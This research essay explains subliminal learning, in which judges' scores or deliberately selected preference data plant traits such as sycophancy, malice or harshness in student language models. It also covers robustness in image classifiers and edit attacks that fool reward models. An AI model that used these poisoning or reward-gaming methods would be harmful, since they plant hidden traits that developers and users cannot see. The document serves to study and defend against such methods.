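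The way OpenAI trains its models is another reason to think that more than the final policy matters. A policy's responses became training examples for later models, so GPT-5.5 still overused the creature words even though OpenAI had already retired the personality that started the habit. Correcting the score alone would not have been enough, because the words were also in the examples.

Still, the outcome was closer to the reply's prediction than to a disaster. The habit grew gradually, people complained, and OpenAI found the cause while the consequences were still mostly comic. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality about four months after the first count, and another model came out with the habit after that.

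This was also an easy case because "goblin" is a conspicuous word. OpenAI relied on it to find the personality responsible, sort training responses into two groups and search the examples. If the score had instead favoured a slight shift in the frequency of many ordinary words, the same formula would have amplified that shift, but users would have had nothing specific to complain about and OpenAI would have had no single word to count.

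## Traits passed on through a judge's scores

A judge's scores can pass on a preference even if the responses contain no word connected with it, so a word search would not reveal it. Researchers study this as a form of *subliminal learning*, in which one language model acquires a trait of another from data that never mention the trait. Experiments on subliminal learning come closer than audits of reward models to showing that text can carry a signal humans cannot perceive, although the researchers gave the models these traits on purpose and the scores had only small effects.

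### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025 and later published the work in *Nature*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions for a conversation) saying that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the responses that contained nothing but numbers and separators, and trained a student, a copy of the same model without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than before the training.

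The prompt slightly changes which digits the teacher picks. According to Nief and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) traced the effect to the places in the lists where teacher and student would choose different digits. Leaving those places out of training eliminated the effect.

The effect depends heavily on the training method and the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original network unchanged and learns a small addition to it, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one series, where the trait was a love of wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Training the whole network removed the effect. The rank-32 figure was measured with the system prompt used in training,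 and it fell to 12.9% with no system prompt.

A student that shows no effect may still have trained on data that contain the trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) studied two Llama models that had learned almost nothing from such lists. Both models acquired the preference when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers.

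### Preference labels from a judge that loves cats

In those experiments, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. A judge normally gives only a verdict on the student's text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether verdicts alone can pass on the judge's traits.

Their student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy of the model served as the judge and gave each list the score

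log P(list | "You love cats") − log P(list | neutral prompt)

The researchers labelled the highest-scoring list as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. They trained one student on these labels and another with the labels swapped, then used differently worded questions to ask both students to choose a favourite from five animals. The table shows the share of questions on which the first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second. If the labels had no effect, the share would be about 50%.

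| Training method and judge | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization, judge's probabilities | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Imitation of the preferred lists, judge's probabilities | 70% | 96% | 84% |
| Direct preference optimization, judge answers in words | 0% | 12% | 34% |

In the first row, both students saw the same pairs of lists, so only the direction of the labels can explain the difference. Magistrali and colleagues describe this as a channel of one bit per pair. But the judge's scores also determined which two of the five lists formed each pair. Together with the direction of the label, that allows 20 outcomes per pair, or a little over four bits.

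The last row is for a more typical judge, which saw two lists and named the one it preferred. The 0% for cats means that the student trained on the normal labels liked cats less than the other student on every question, not that the labels had no effect. With a judge trained to love the animal, the results were between 58% and 84% for lions and pandas but no more than 2% for cats. The evidence that a judge can pass on a trait this way is therefore much weaker when the judge answers in words.

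The researchers also report that the effect can grow if the trained student writes new lists for a second round. It grew for all three animals when students imitated the preferred lists, but shrank for all three when students were trained with direct preference optimization.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

Subtracting the neutral score isolates the effect of the cat prompt, but developers who train a model on a judge's scores normally use the whole score. Kim and Choi (2026) also used the whole score in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate that 96% to 99.6% of a judge's effect is shared by judges with different animals, so the trait had to pass through the remaining 0.4% to 4%.

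They used group relative policy optimization, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The student writes eight responses to each prompt, and the procedure turns the judge's scores into

advantage = (score − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

It then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The student never sees anything the judge writes.

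The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They wrote lists of either invented words or numbers with two decimal places, under rules that excluded the animals' names. Each judge was built on the same model as its student, and either a system prompt or extra training gave it a preference for an animal. The judge scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to it.

This kind of training can change a student's animal preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs with the same starting weights and prompts. For example, one student had a judge that loved sloths and the other had a judge that loved lemurs. They measured each student's preference B as the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 sentences, and after 80 training steps they calculated

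S = ½ × (change in B with the sloth judge − change in B with the lemur judge)

In one set of eight pairs, B fell by an average of 0.59 with the sloth judge and 0.77 with the lemur judge, so S was 0.09. The students of both judges moved towards lemurs on average, but those of the sloth judge moved less. In this experiment, "transfer" always means this kind of difference between paired students.

The experiment had 48 conditions, combining two students, two ways of making a judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two conditions because most of the lists broke the rules even before training. Transfer appeared in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in twenty such findings should be false. An eighteenth narrowly missed that threshold, but they count it as established under a looser one. All 18 were in the judge's direction, and six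 used numbers, which can't contain any letter of an animal's name. Ten remain under a stricter correction that allows for dependence between conditions.

The effects were small. S averaged about 0.035 across the 18 conditions, so the odds of choosing one animal in a pair over the other, such as "sloth" over "lemur", differed between paired students by a factor of about 1.07 (e^(2 × 0.035)). The factor ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18.

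### Four stages

Kim and Choi explain which conditions showed transfer with an approximation for a single training step:

change in B ≈ η × Σ advantage(c) × k(c)

The sum runs over the student's lists c, η is the learning rate, and k(c) is how far the student would move towards sloths if list c became more probable. Suppose the sloth judge gives list 1 an advantage 0.1 higher than the lemur judge does, and list 2 an advantage 0.1 lower. If k is 2 for list 1 and −1 for list 2, the sloth judge's student moves 0.3η further towards sloths than the lemur judge's student, because 0.1 × 2 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.3. If k is 2 for both lists, the two effects cancel. The gap between the students therefore depends on whether the judges disagree about lists that affect the student's preference differently.

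They divide the process into four stages, and transfer can fail at any of them:

1. *Emission.* The judge's animal has to affect its scores. Judges with different animals disagreed measurably more than judges with the same animal in 45 of the 46 conditions.
2. *Absorption.* The lists that a judge favours because of its animal have to be ones that push the student towards that animal. Kim and Choi measure this as the correlation between the judges' disagreement and k, which ranged from −0.47 to 0.42.
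3. *Transfer.* The pushes have to add up over 80 steps, while the student and its lists keep changing. In some conditions the correlation changed sign along the way.
4. *Behaviour.* The shift has to reach the words the student would use in an answer.

Nearly every judge passed the first stage, emission, so emission can't explain why only some conditions showed transfer. Absorption explains part of the difference. In 35 conditions where the researchers could average absorption over eight versions of each judge, it correlated with transfer at 0.49. But it predicted individual cases poorly, and the condition with the highest absorption showed no detectable transfer.

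To test whether the judges' disagreement caused the transfer, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and trained on

reward = average of the two scores + α × half their difference

The student receives its normal reward when α = 1, and both students in a pair receive the same reward when α = 0. Setting α to 0 removed the transfer in the two conditions tested, although the students changed as much overall and followed the rules as well as before. Students with the same reward should not differ systematically, so the test mainly confirms that nothing else about the paired runs had produced the difference. It also shows that the transfer depended on a small part of the reward, which made up only a few per cent of its variance.

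Another test replaced each group's eight scores with fixed values that kept only their order. Transfer did not detectably change, so even a judge that only ranks responses could pass on a trait.

### Letters and the size of numbers

Kim and Choi partly identified the patterns that the judges favoured. In all 22 conditions with invented words, a judge preferred lists whose letters overlapped with the name of its favourite animal. For instance, a judge that loved sloths slightly favoured words containing letters from "sloth". With numbers, the judge leaned towards larger or smaller ones depending on its animal, but the direction was unrelated to the animal's real size.

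People could easily read every list without connecting it to sloths. But anyone who knew about the letters could count them, and anyone can compare the size of numbers, so these signals are better described as unnoticed than undetectable. The letters and number sizes don't explain all of the judges' disagreement, and the rest may be harder to describe.

Much of the signal also came from the animal's name rather than from the judge's liking for the animal. Judges told "You hate sloths" largely kept the same preference for larger or smaller numbers. Across six conditions, transfer occurred in five when the prompt said that the judge loved the animal, in three when it said that the judge hated it, and in two when it said only that the judge had read about it. When paired prompts differed only in which animal the judge liked and which it disliked, the signal in the scores fell to a fifth or less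 of its usual level. A judge's scores can therefore reveal little about a clear preference, and they can reveal an association even when the judge has no preference.

### Judges built on other models

When Kim and Choi gave the Llama student a Qwen judge and the Qwen student a Llama judge, none of the 46 conditions met their criterion for transfer. Larger judges with 8 billion parameters, including ones from the student's own family, also produced no detectable transfer in 16 tests.

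These judges still passed the first stage, but their animal affected the scores of different lists. Their disagreements never correlated above 0.12 with those of the student's usual judges. Most of the overlap came from letters in the animals' names, which judges of every kind favoured. With eight pairs of students per condition, the tests could have missed small effects. Still, pooled across the conditions, transfer was clearly stronger from the student's own model than from the other family.

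The risk may therefore be greatest when a developer uses a model to judge a copy of itself. The result also limits what the experiment implies for ordinary reward models, which learn to score from preference data. Kim and Choi's judges instead scored each list by the probability they assigned to it. No one wanted the lists for their content, so there was also no real quality for the scores to measure.

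### From a preference to an answer

The student's answers often stayed the same even when their probabilities shifted. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve conditions and found that the choice of animal had changed in two, where the paired students differed by 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points. Neither difference was significant after correcting for the number of tests, and one came from a condition where transfer had not been established.

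The form of the animal's name seems to affect whether a student's answers change. In two conditions that used Llama students, prompted judges and numbers, transfer was twice as large for sloths and lemurs as for warblers and slugs, but the students' answers changed only for warblers and slugs. For those animals, the shift had reached the capitalised singular, such as "Warbler", which is how a direct answer begins.

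Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with dispositions that a developer might not want. In the prompts, they told one judge that it loved being harsh and the paired judge that it loved being gentle. Two other pairs contrasted rude with polite and persuasive with neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. They later completed sentences about themselves, such as "I am", with one of the two adjectives.

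Each of the twelve conditions had 40 pairs of students. Six conditions showed transfer at the end of training, five of them with the Qwen student. Students shifted in the judge's direction in four of the six and in the opposite direction in the other two. In one of those two, students whose judge valued rudeness leaned towards "polite" compared with their paired students. The clearest result was for harshness with Qwen and invented words, where the average shift was almost as large as the standard deviation between pairs.

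Harshness and rudeness also affected the Qwen student's answers to questions about its own manner, but the share of choices implied by its probabilities changed by at most one percentage point. These questions measure how a student describes itself, which may differ from how harshly it treats a user.

Absorption measured before training was somewhat useful as a warning of transfer. The three conditions with absorption closest to zero never showed transfer, and the other nine all began to shift in the direction that absorption predicted. Two of those nine later went against the judge, so the early measurement doesn't reliably predict the final outcome. To run the check, a developer also has to name a disposition and its opposite, which is a limit of most reward model audits.

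### Selecting ordinary preference data

A trait can also pass between different models through ordinary text. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) did not generate any data. They took an existing preference dataset and kept the pairs that best matched a chosen system prompt s, such as one expressing a love of owls. Each pair's score is

[log P(preferred | s) − log P(rejected | s)] − [log P(preferred) − log P(rejected)]

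where the second bracket leaves out the system prompt. If the gap between the two log-probabilities is 2.0 without the prompt and 2.1 with it, the pair scores 0.1. In the experiments that one of the researchers describes in a lecture, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), they kept the top tenth of the pairs and removed any that were directly related to the trait. They then trained a student on the rest, without the system prompt.

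The method rests on an approximation that holds fairly well for many language models:

log P(response r | prompt p, system prompt s) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

Here ψ and φ turn text into long lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding the results. Adding a system prompt then amounts to moving in a fixed direction, and nearly every pair of responses points very slightly along that direction or against it. Suppose 10,000 selected pairs each contribute 0.03 along the "owl" direction and a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, along an unrelated direction. The owl contributions add up to 300, while the random ones mostly cancel and typically leave about 100. The 10,000 weak numbers in the task that Tsipras and colleagues devised were so useful for the same reason.

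According to Shetty, models trained on selected pairs mentioned a chosen animal in unrelated answers. One warned about "the elephant in the bushes" when asked about household budgeting. Others answered in a foreign language after training only on English examples, or took on the persona of an evil ruler.

Hu and colleagues repeated the method for sycophancy and for malicious behaviour. They used a 1-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, then trained that model and four unrelated ones on those pairs. All five showed more of the intended trait than they had before training, and more than they did when trained on randomly chosen pairs.

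Different models could learn from these pairs but not from Kim and Choi's lists, probably because the models represent the meaning of ordinary text in similar ways. That shared meaning could also make the signal easier for people to see. If responses chosen for sycophancy are slightly warmer on average, a reader who compared hundreds of them might notice. In lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) warn that a single pair can look harmless even when the whole selection has a strong effect. They think this kind of training amplifies tendencies the model already had.

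Someone chose these pairs to plant a trait. The pairs in an ordinary preference dataset lean in different directions, so many of them should cancel out. But Hu and colleagues cite early evidence of similar effects in data that nobody designed to produce them.

### Recovering the trait from the data

Reading the data is a poor way to find a planted trait. Hu and colleagues note that language models which inspected the number lists could not work out the teacher's animal. Their own method, SALVE, instead looks for the system prompt that makes the data most probable. If the teacher wrote the lists under a prompt s\*, the average error of a model with prompt s is

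constant + KL( P(lists | s\*) ‖ P(lists | s) )

The divergence is zero when s is the teacher's prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for any other prompt, so a perfect search would recover the original wording.

There are far too many possible prompts to try, so SALVE starts with 128 lists of numbers that stand in for the tokens of a system prompt. It adjusts them to make the data as probable as possible, then asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The replies are unreliable, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence. In each round, it tries 16 continuations of each of the four best prompts so far and keeps the four that fit the data best.

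Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on number lists for each of four animals. It recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One such prompt described "a profound love for cats". The method SALVE builds on did so in 7 runs, and seven other methods did so in none. SALVE also recovered the animal from lists that had not changed the student's preference.

Prompt recovery also worked on the selected preference data, but less consistently. To grade a recovered prompt, the researchers had one language model guess from it how training might change behaviour, and another check whether any guess matched the planted trait. For almost all the students, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that scored well, while prompts from randomly chosen pairs scored close to zero. Some recovered prompts contained irrelevant invented details. For example, one for sycophancy followed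 a promise to give only compliments with judgemental remarks about carbohydrates.

SALVE can reveal a trait without identifying the pattern that carries it, so a developer who sees a prompt about cats learns what the data may teach, but not which digits teach it. It will also probably find only a dataset's strongest effects, because one short prompt can't express everything a model learns in training. Hu and colleagues tested it on fixed datasets, but in Kim and Choi's experiments the student keeps writing new lists and the trait is in the scores.

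### Comparison with the relabelled images

The reasoning is similar to that of the experiment with relabelled photographs. One model creates a faint pattern in material that seems unrelated to what the second model is meant to learn. The second model trains on that material, and researchers then test it on ordinary inputs. If it has learned something that helps on the test, the training material must have contained the pattern.

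The analogy fails because the two patterns predict different things. The altered cat pictures contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of deer, so the new classifier could recognise real deer. A preference for the letters in "sloth" predicts the score of one particular judge, not whether a person would call a response good or harmful. The experiments with judges included no human verdicts. They show that scores can pass on a hidden preference, but they don't measure how far existing reward models rely on hidden patterns to reproduce human judgments.

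The two cases also differ in how many kinds of model can learn the pattern. Several types of image network could learn from the same relabelled photographs, which suggests the patterns are features of the data. Kim and Choi detected no transfer between model families, so most of what their judges passed on looks more like a quirk that a model shares with its copies. The selected preference pairs are closer to the photographs, because unrelated models learned the same trait from those pairs.

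## Robustly trained image classifiers compared with people

Experiments after 2023 show that image classifiers with high robust accuracy still classify many images differently from people. Earlier experiments gave some support to the idea that adversarial training might lead a classifier to rely on the same features as people, because it teaches the classifier to resist small changes that people ignore.

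### Features that also sway people

Tsipras and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected a network's output. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks but showed recognisable parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. Mouton and colleagues later found the same contrast with kidney scans. Tsipras and colleagues also let an attack make much larger changes to images than the training had covered. The results looked like noisy copies of the original when the attack targeted an ordinary network, but often like pictures of another class when it targeted an adversarially trained one.

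Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how altering a photograph affects the category people see in it. They altered photographs of nine kinds of animal and showed each one for 200 milliseconds to online participants, who chose one of the nine. The altered photographs were at a straight-line distance of up to 30 from the originals. A distance of 30 is equivalent to changing each of a photograph's 150,528 colour values by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255.

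Image changes designed using an ordinary ResNet-50 had little effect on people. With changes of the same size designed using an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed the change at a particular animal, participants chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. The disruption was much the same whether people saw the image for 100 milliseconds, 800 milliseconds or something in between.

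Some of the features a robust network uses therefore also influence people. But the image changes were ten times as large as those used in the network's training, and people needed changes about twice as large as a robust network did to be affected equally.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked instead for differences between images that don't affect a network. They started from noise and adjusted it until the network's internal activity at a chosen layer matched its activity for a photograph, say of a dog. The later layers then respond to both images in nearly the same way. When the images were matched at the last layers of ordinary networks, people sorting them into 16 categories did hardly better than guessing.

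Adversarial training made these images easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Training on random changes of the same size did not help. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not produce significantly more recognisable images. Feather and colleagues conclude that some aspect of adversarial training other than robustness itself makes the images easier to recognise.

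Comparisons with the brain since then have given mixed results. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with activity in the visual areas V4 and IT. The networks closely resembled one another but were no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks. But a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues found that researchers can control neurons in the visual cortex more strongly with adversarially trained networks than with ordinary ones. These results can both be true if adversarially trained networks share some sensitivities with the brain but combine them differently.

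### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust classifiers sort images into the same categories as people. They used four adversarially trained networks: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L. For each image they took two of these and gave each a different target, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. They then searched for an image that maximises

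log P₁(lion | image) + log P₂(race car | image)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the two networks assign. The sum approaches its maximum of zero only if both networks are confident in their conflicting answers.

The search covered only images that BigGAN, an image generator, can produce. In a 2020 study, Golan and colleagues had adjusted pixels directly. When both classifiers were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the resulting images. BigGAN's images don't always look natural, but they contain object-like shapes.

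Reznik and colleagues used six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of categories, and made three images for each combination, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so every image received ten judgements. For each image, they chose between the two target categories and rated their confidence.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made to set it against another network | 48.6–51.3% |
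| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Made with the other three networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, average | All | 67.3% |
| Another person, average | All | 81.3% |

The figures of 48.6% to 51.3% must average 50% because of the design. On each image, two networks give opposite answers and the person must choose one, so exactly one network matches the person. Each network also faces the other three equally often. The average therefore doesn't measure how well the four networks match people in general.

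The networks could have scored differently from one another. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The result with real people therefore shows that none of the four networks is much closer to people than the others. It doesn't show how often the networks go wrong, because even two classifiers that match people on almost every image will disagree on a few, and a search for disagreement will find them.

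The images show that each network makes confident mistakes on pictures people find easy to classify. When participants said they were certain, their choice matched that of most other people about 93% of the time, while the networks' agreement with them was still near 50%.

The comparison with 17 further networks is fairer because the researchers did not use those networks to make or select the images, and they excluded close relatives of the four original networks. The 17 networks' agreement with individual people averaged 67.3%, 14 percentage points less than people's agreement with one another. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks exceeded chance by a little over half as much as another person would.

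Even this comparison probably makes the networks look worse than they would on ordinary photographs. The researchers chose images that divide robust networks, without similarly selecting for disagreement among people, and the 17 networks may share some weaknesses with the original four. The 17 also differed from one another on these images about as much as they differed from people, with pairwise agreement of only 67.2%.

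Reznik and colleagues did not test any ordinary networks, so their results can't show whether adversarial training brought the networks' judgments closer to people's. Golan and colleagues had compared ordinary and robust networks on simpler pictures, and people usually agreed with the robust network. Among the 17 networks, though, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

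A disagreement between a network and people also does not show which signal the network used. A network that answers "lion" when people see a race car may be responding to a pattern nobody can perceive or giving too much weight to a visible texture.

### How many directions a class extends in

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the full set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's confidence passed 90%. They repeated this many times and calculated

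dimension = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the samples along the i-th of their main directions of variation. If samples vary equally in three directions, the dimension is 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is 144/102, or about 1.4, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

For CIFAR-10, the dimension can be at most 3,072, the number of values in an image. Each class had a dimension of about 3,060 for an ordinary network, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap was even larger for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with over 130,000 dimensions for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

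Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains why adversarial examples exist. Suppose a class extends in d of the D possible directions and sits at a random place among all possible images. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each direction in which the class does not extend adds 1/6 to its squared distance from a random image:

squared distance ≈ (D − d) / 6

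This simplified version assumes that the class extends far enough in the other directions. With D = 3,072, the distance is about 23 when d = 20 and about 1.4 when d = 3,060. A small change to any image is therefore enough to reach a class that extends in nearly every direction.

The researchers tested this on 18 networks. As robust accuracy rose, dimension fell and the classes moved further from random images. The table shows four of the networks.

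| Robust accuracy | Dimension | Appearance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | Noise |
| 43% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
| 60% | 289 (horse) and 307 (dog) in two of the lowest classes | Some recognisable horses and dogs |
| 71% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog) and 140 (horse) in the lowest classes | Some recognisable deer, dogs and horses |

Even the most robust networks had an average dimension of about 250 across all ten classes, roughly 25 times that of photographs. In most classes, their samples still looked like noise. These networks can therefore assign high confidence to a label such as "truck" because of patterns that people can't connect with trucks.

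The dimensions are less informative than they seem because the sampling starts from random noise, which has a dimension close to 3,072 on this measure. If a network accepts a noise image after only a tiny change to the image, the samples stay close to the noise and keep its high dimension. The figure of 3,060 may therefore mostly reflect how little a noise image has to change before an ordinary network accepts it.

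The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. The stricter threshold could account for some of the fall in dimension.

The human side of the comparison is also indirect. Salvatore and colleagues used photographs to represent the images people would accept, but people would also recognise a drawing of a cat or a grainy copy of a photograph. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have a lower dimension, so the correlation doesn't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust.

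### What stability under small changes guarantees

Researchers measure robust accuracy with known attacks, so a stronger attack might still succeed. The permitted changes also cover only a small region around each image. On ImageNet, researchers usually let each pixel value change by up to 4 steps out of 255, which keeps the altered image within a Euclidean distance of about 6 from the original. Gaziv and colleagues changed images by a distance of up to 30, which is still well below the usual distance between two photographs. Most possible images therefore lie outside the regions that adversarial training covers, including many that a person would classify easily. Reznik and colleagues point out that the training gives no direct guidance about where the boundaries between categories should be outside those regions.

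An image classifier that copes with one kind of change to an image may not cope with another. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs covered with semi-transparent coloured patterns. The networks became better at handling patterns with a new structure, but not patterns in new colours. Six people who classified photographs under such patterns stayed above 93% accuracy even when the patterns were at their most opaque.

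Adversarial training is also unlikely to discourage visible shortcuts that small pixel changes can't remove. Changing each pixel slightly won't turn a green background brown, so a classifier can keep treating green as a sign of a frog and still be robust.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy robust classifiers lose on unaltered images by comparing the published accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary ones. The average loss in the table covers only robust models for which Bunzel found an ordinary model of exactly the same design. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

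| Dataset and permitted change | Average loss, same design | Most robust model, ordinary accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per value | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per value | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per value | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

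The newest robust model in the comparison is from 2024. The ordinary models' figures come from other researchers' papers and model collections, so differences in training methods and data also affect the losses.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training must reduce ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues devised an artificial task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, and suggested that the same conflict might explain the loss of accuracy on photographs. In their experiments, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it when there were many.

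*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not built into image classification. In standard test sets, the small changes allowed in robustness tests are rarely enough to turn an image from one class into an image from another. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images should therefore be possible, but current training methods may fail to find it.

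Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found evidence that the training method causes some of the loss in ordinary accuracy. They identified training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack one-tenth the usual size could make it misclassify. Using weaker attacks on these images during training barely affected robust accuracy, and at the right strength it improved ordinary accuracy. The loss therefore doesn't measure the share of accuracy that depends on non-robust features, because better training can recover some of it with little effect on robustness.

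## Robust training of reward models

Text has no obvious counterpart to the small pixel changes used in adversarial training for images, so researchers who want a robust reward model have to choose which changes to a response should not affect its score. They have tried typos, word swaps, inserted sentences and paraphrases, and some have trained language models to find responses that a reward model overrates.

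A reward model whose scores stay stable under an irrelevant change should depend less on the unendorsed signal that the change affects. It may still depend on other unendorsed signals, or come to depend on them more.

### When a rejected response overtakes the chosen one

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) start with a chosen response and a rejected one that the reward model ranks correctly, then edit the rejected one. They count it as a failure if the reward model scores the edited response above the chosen one. This criterion doesn't require anyone to rate the quality or harmfulness of each edited text.

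The researchers used three kinds of edit:

- *rudimentary edits*, which insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words
- *HotFlip swaps*, which use the reward model's own parameters to pick replacement tokens likely to raise the score
- *contextual swaps*, in which another language model proposes words that fit the surrounding text.

For each rejected response, a search ran for up to 512 steps, keeping 16 edited versions at a time. At each step, it tried 16 new edits on each version and kept the highest-scoring results.

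They also inserted random sentences from web pages and Wikipedia into chosen responses and counted any rise in the score as a failure, because an unrelated sentence shouldn't improve a response.

A weakness of the ranking criterion is that it doesn't require the edited response to keep its meaning. When the researchers ran the same attacks on search models, 113 contextual swaps turned part of one passage about trees into a confused account of rats that crave coffee. The query was about caffeine, so the edits had made the passage slightly more relevant. Some edits may likewise improve a rejected response, in which case a higher score is correct.

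### Training against the edits

For rudimentary edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues made a single edit to each training response and added a penalty to the usual loss:

w × max(0, score after the edit − score before the edit)²

The penalty applies only if the edit raises the score, and w sets the penalty's strength. Another method takes the numbers that represent each token and shifts them slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. This is the closest equivalent to the adversarial training used for images. Paraphrase training penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. A combined method uses all of these techniques except paraphrase training.

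The table covers reward models built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, tested on 300 rejected responses to 100 prompts. Cells give the share of attacks that succeeded and the average number of steps, with failed attacks counted as 512 steps. Inserting sentences involves no search, so those cells give only the share.

| Training | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip swaps | Contextual swaps | Inserted sentences |
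|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3%, 98 steps | 95.3%, 94 steps | 99.3%, 49 steps | 2.33% |
| Rudimentary edits | 67.0%, 256 steps | 88.0%, 176 steps | 96.0%, 71 steps | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7%, 226 steps | 68.3%, 258 steps | 97.0%, 76 steps | 2.04% |
| Shifted token numbers | 89.0%, 148 steps | 92.7%, 123 steps | 98.0%, 66 steps | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0%, 163 steps | 92.0%, 142 steps | 97.7%, 74 steps | 0.03% |
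| Paraphrases | 92.7%, 128 steps | 94.0%, 118 steps | 98.7%, 61 steps | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7%, 276 steps | 64.7%, 272 steps | 97.0%, 83 steps | 0.03% |

Training on rudimentary edits also gave some protection against HotFlip swaps, and vice versa. Training on inserted sentences made every other attack harder too, but training on the other edits gave little protection against inserted sentences. The method borrowed from image classifiers gave only modest protection against any of the attacks.

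Training a model against one kind of attack can make it more vulnerable to another. In models that rank search results, training on simple edits slightly raised the success rate of inserted sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%, and training on inserted sentences made simple edits succeed slightly more often.

The combined reward model was the hardest to fool overall, and its average accuracy on two benchmarks barely changed (62.9% compared with 63.3%). But contextual swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, though they took more steps. The researchers used a long search because a shorter one makes a defence look stronger than it is.

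A large model and a lot of training data don't guarantee robustness. Tamber and colleagues attacked three public reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally harder to fool than the one with 8 billion, and inserting sentences raised the score more often in larger models.

These tests measure how hard a reward model is to fool, not which signals it uses. After robust training, a reward model could take three times as many edits to fool and still prefer long responses as strongly as before.

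### Llama policies trained on the combined reward models

Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters using either ordinary or combined reward models. Policies trained with the combined models tended to stay closer to the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token.

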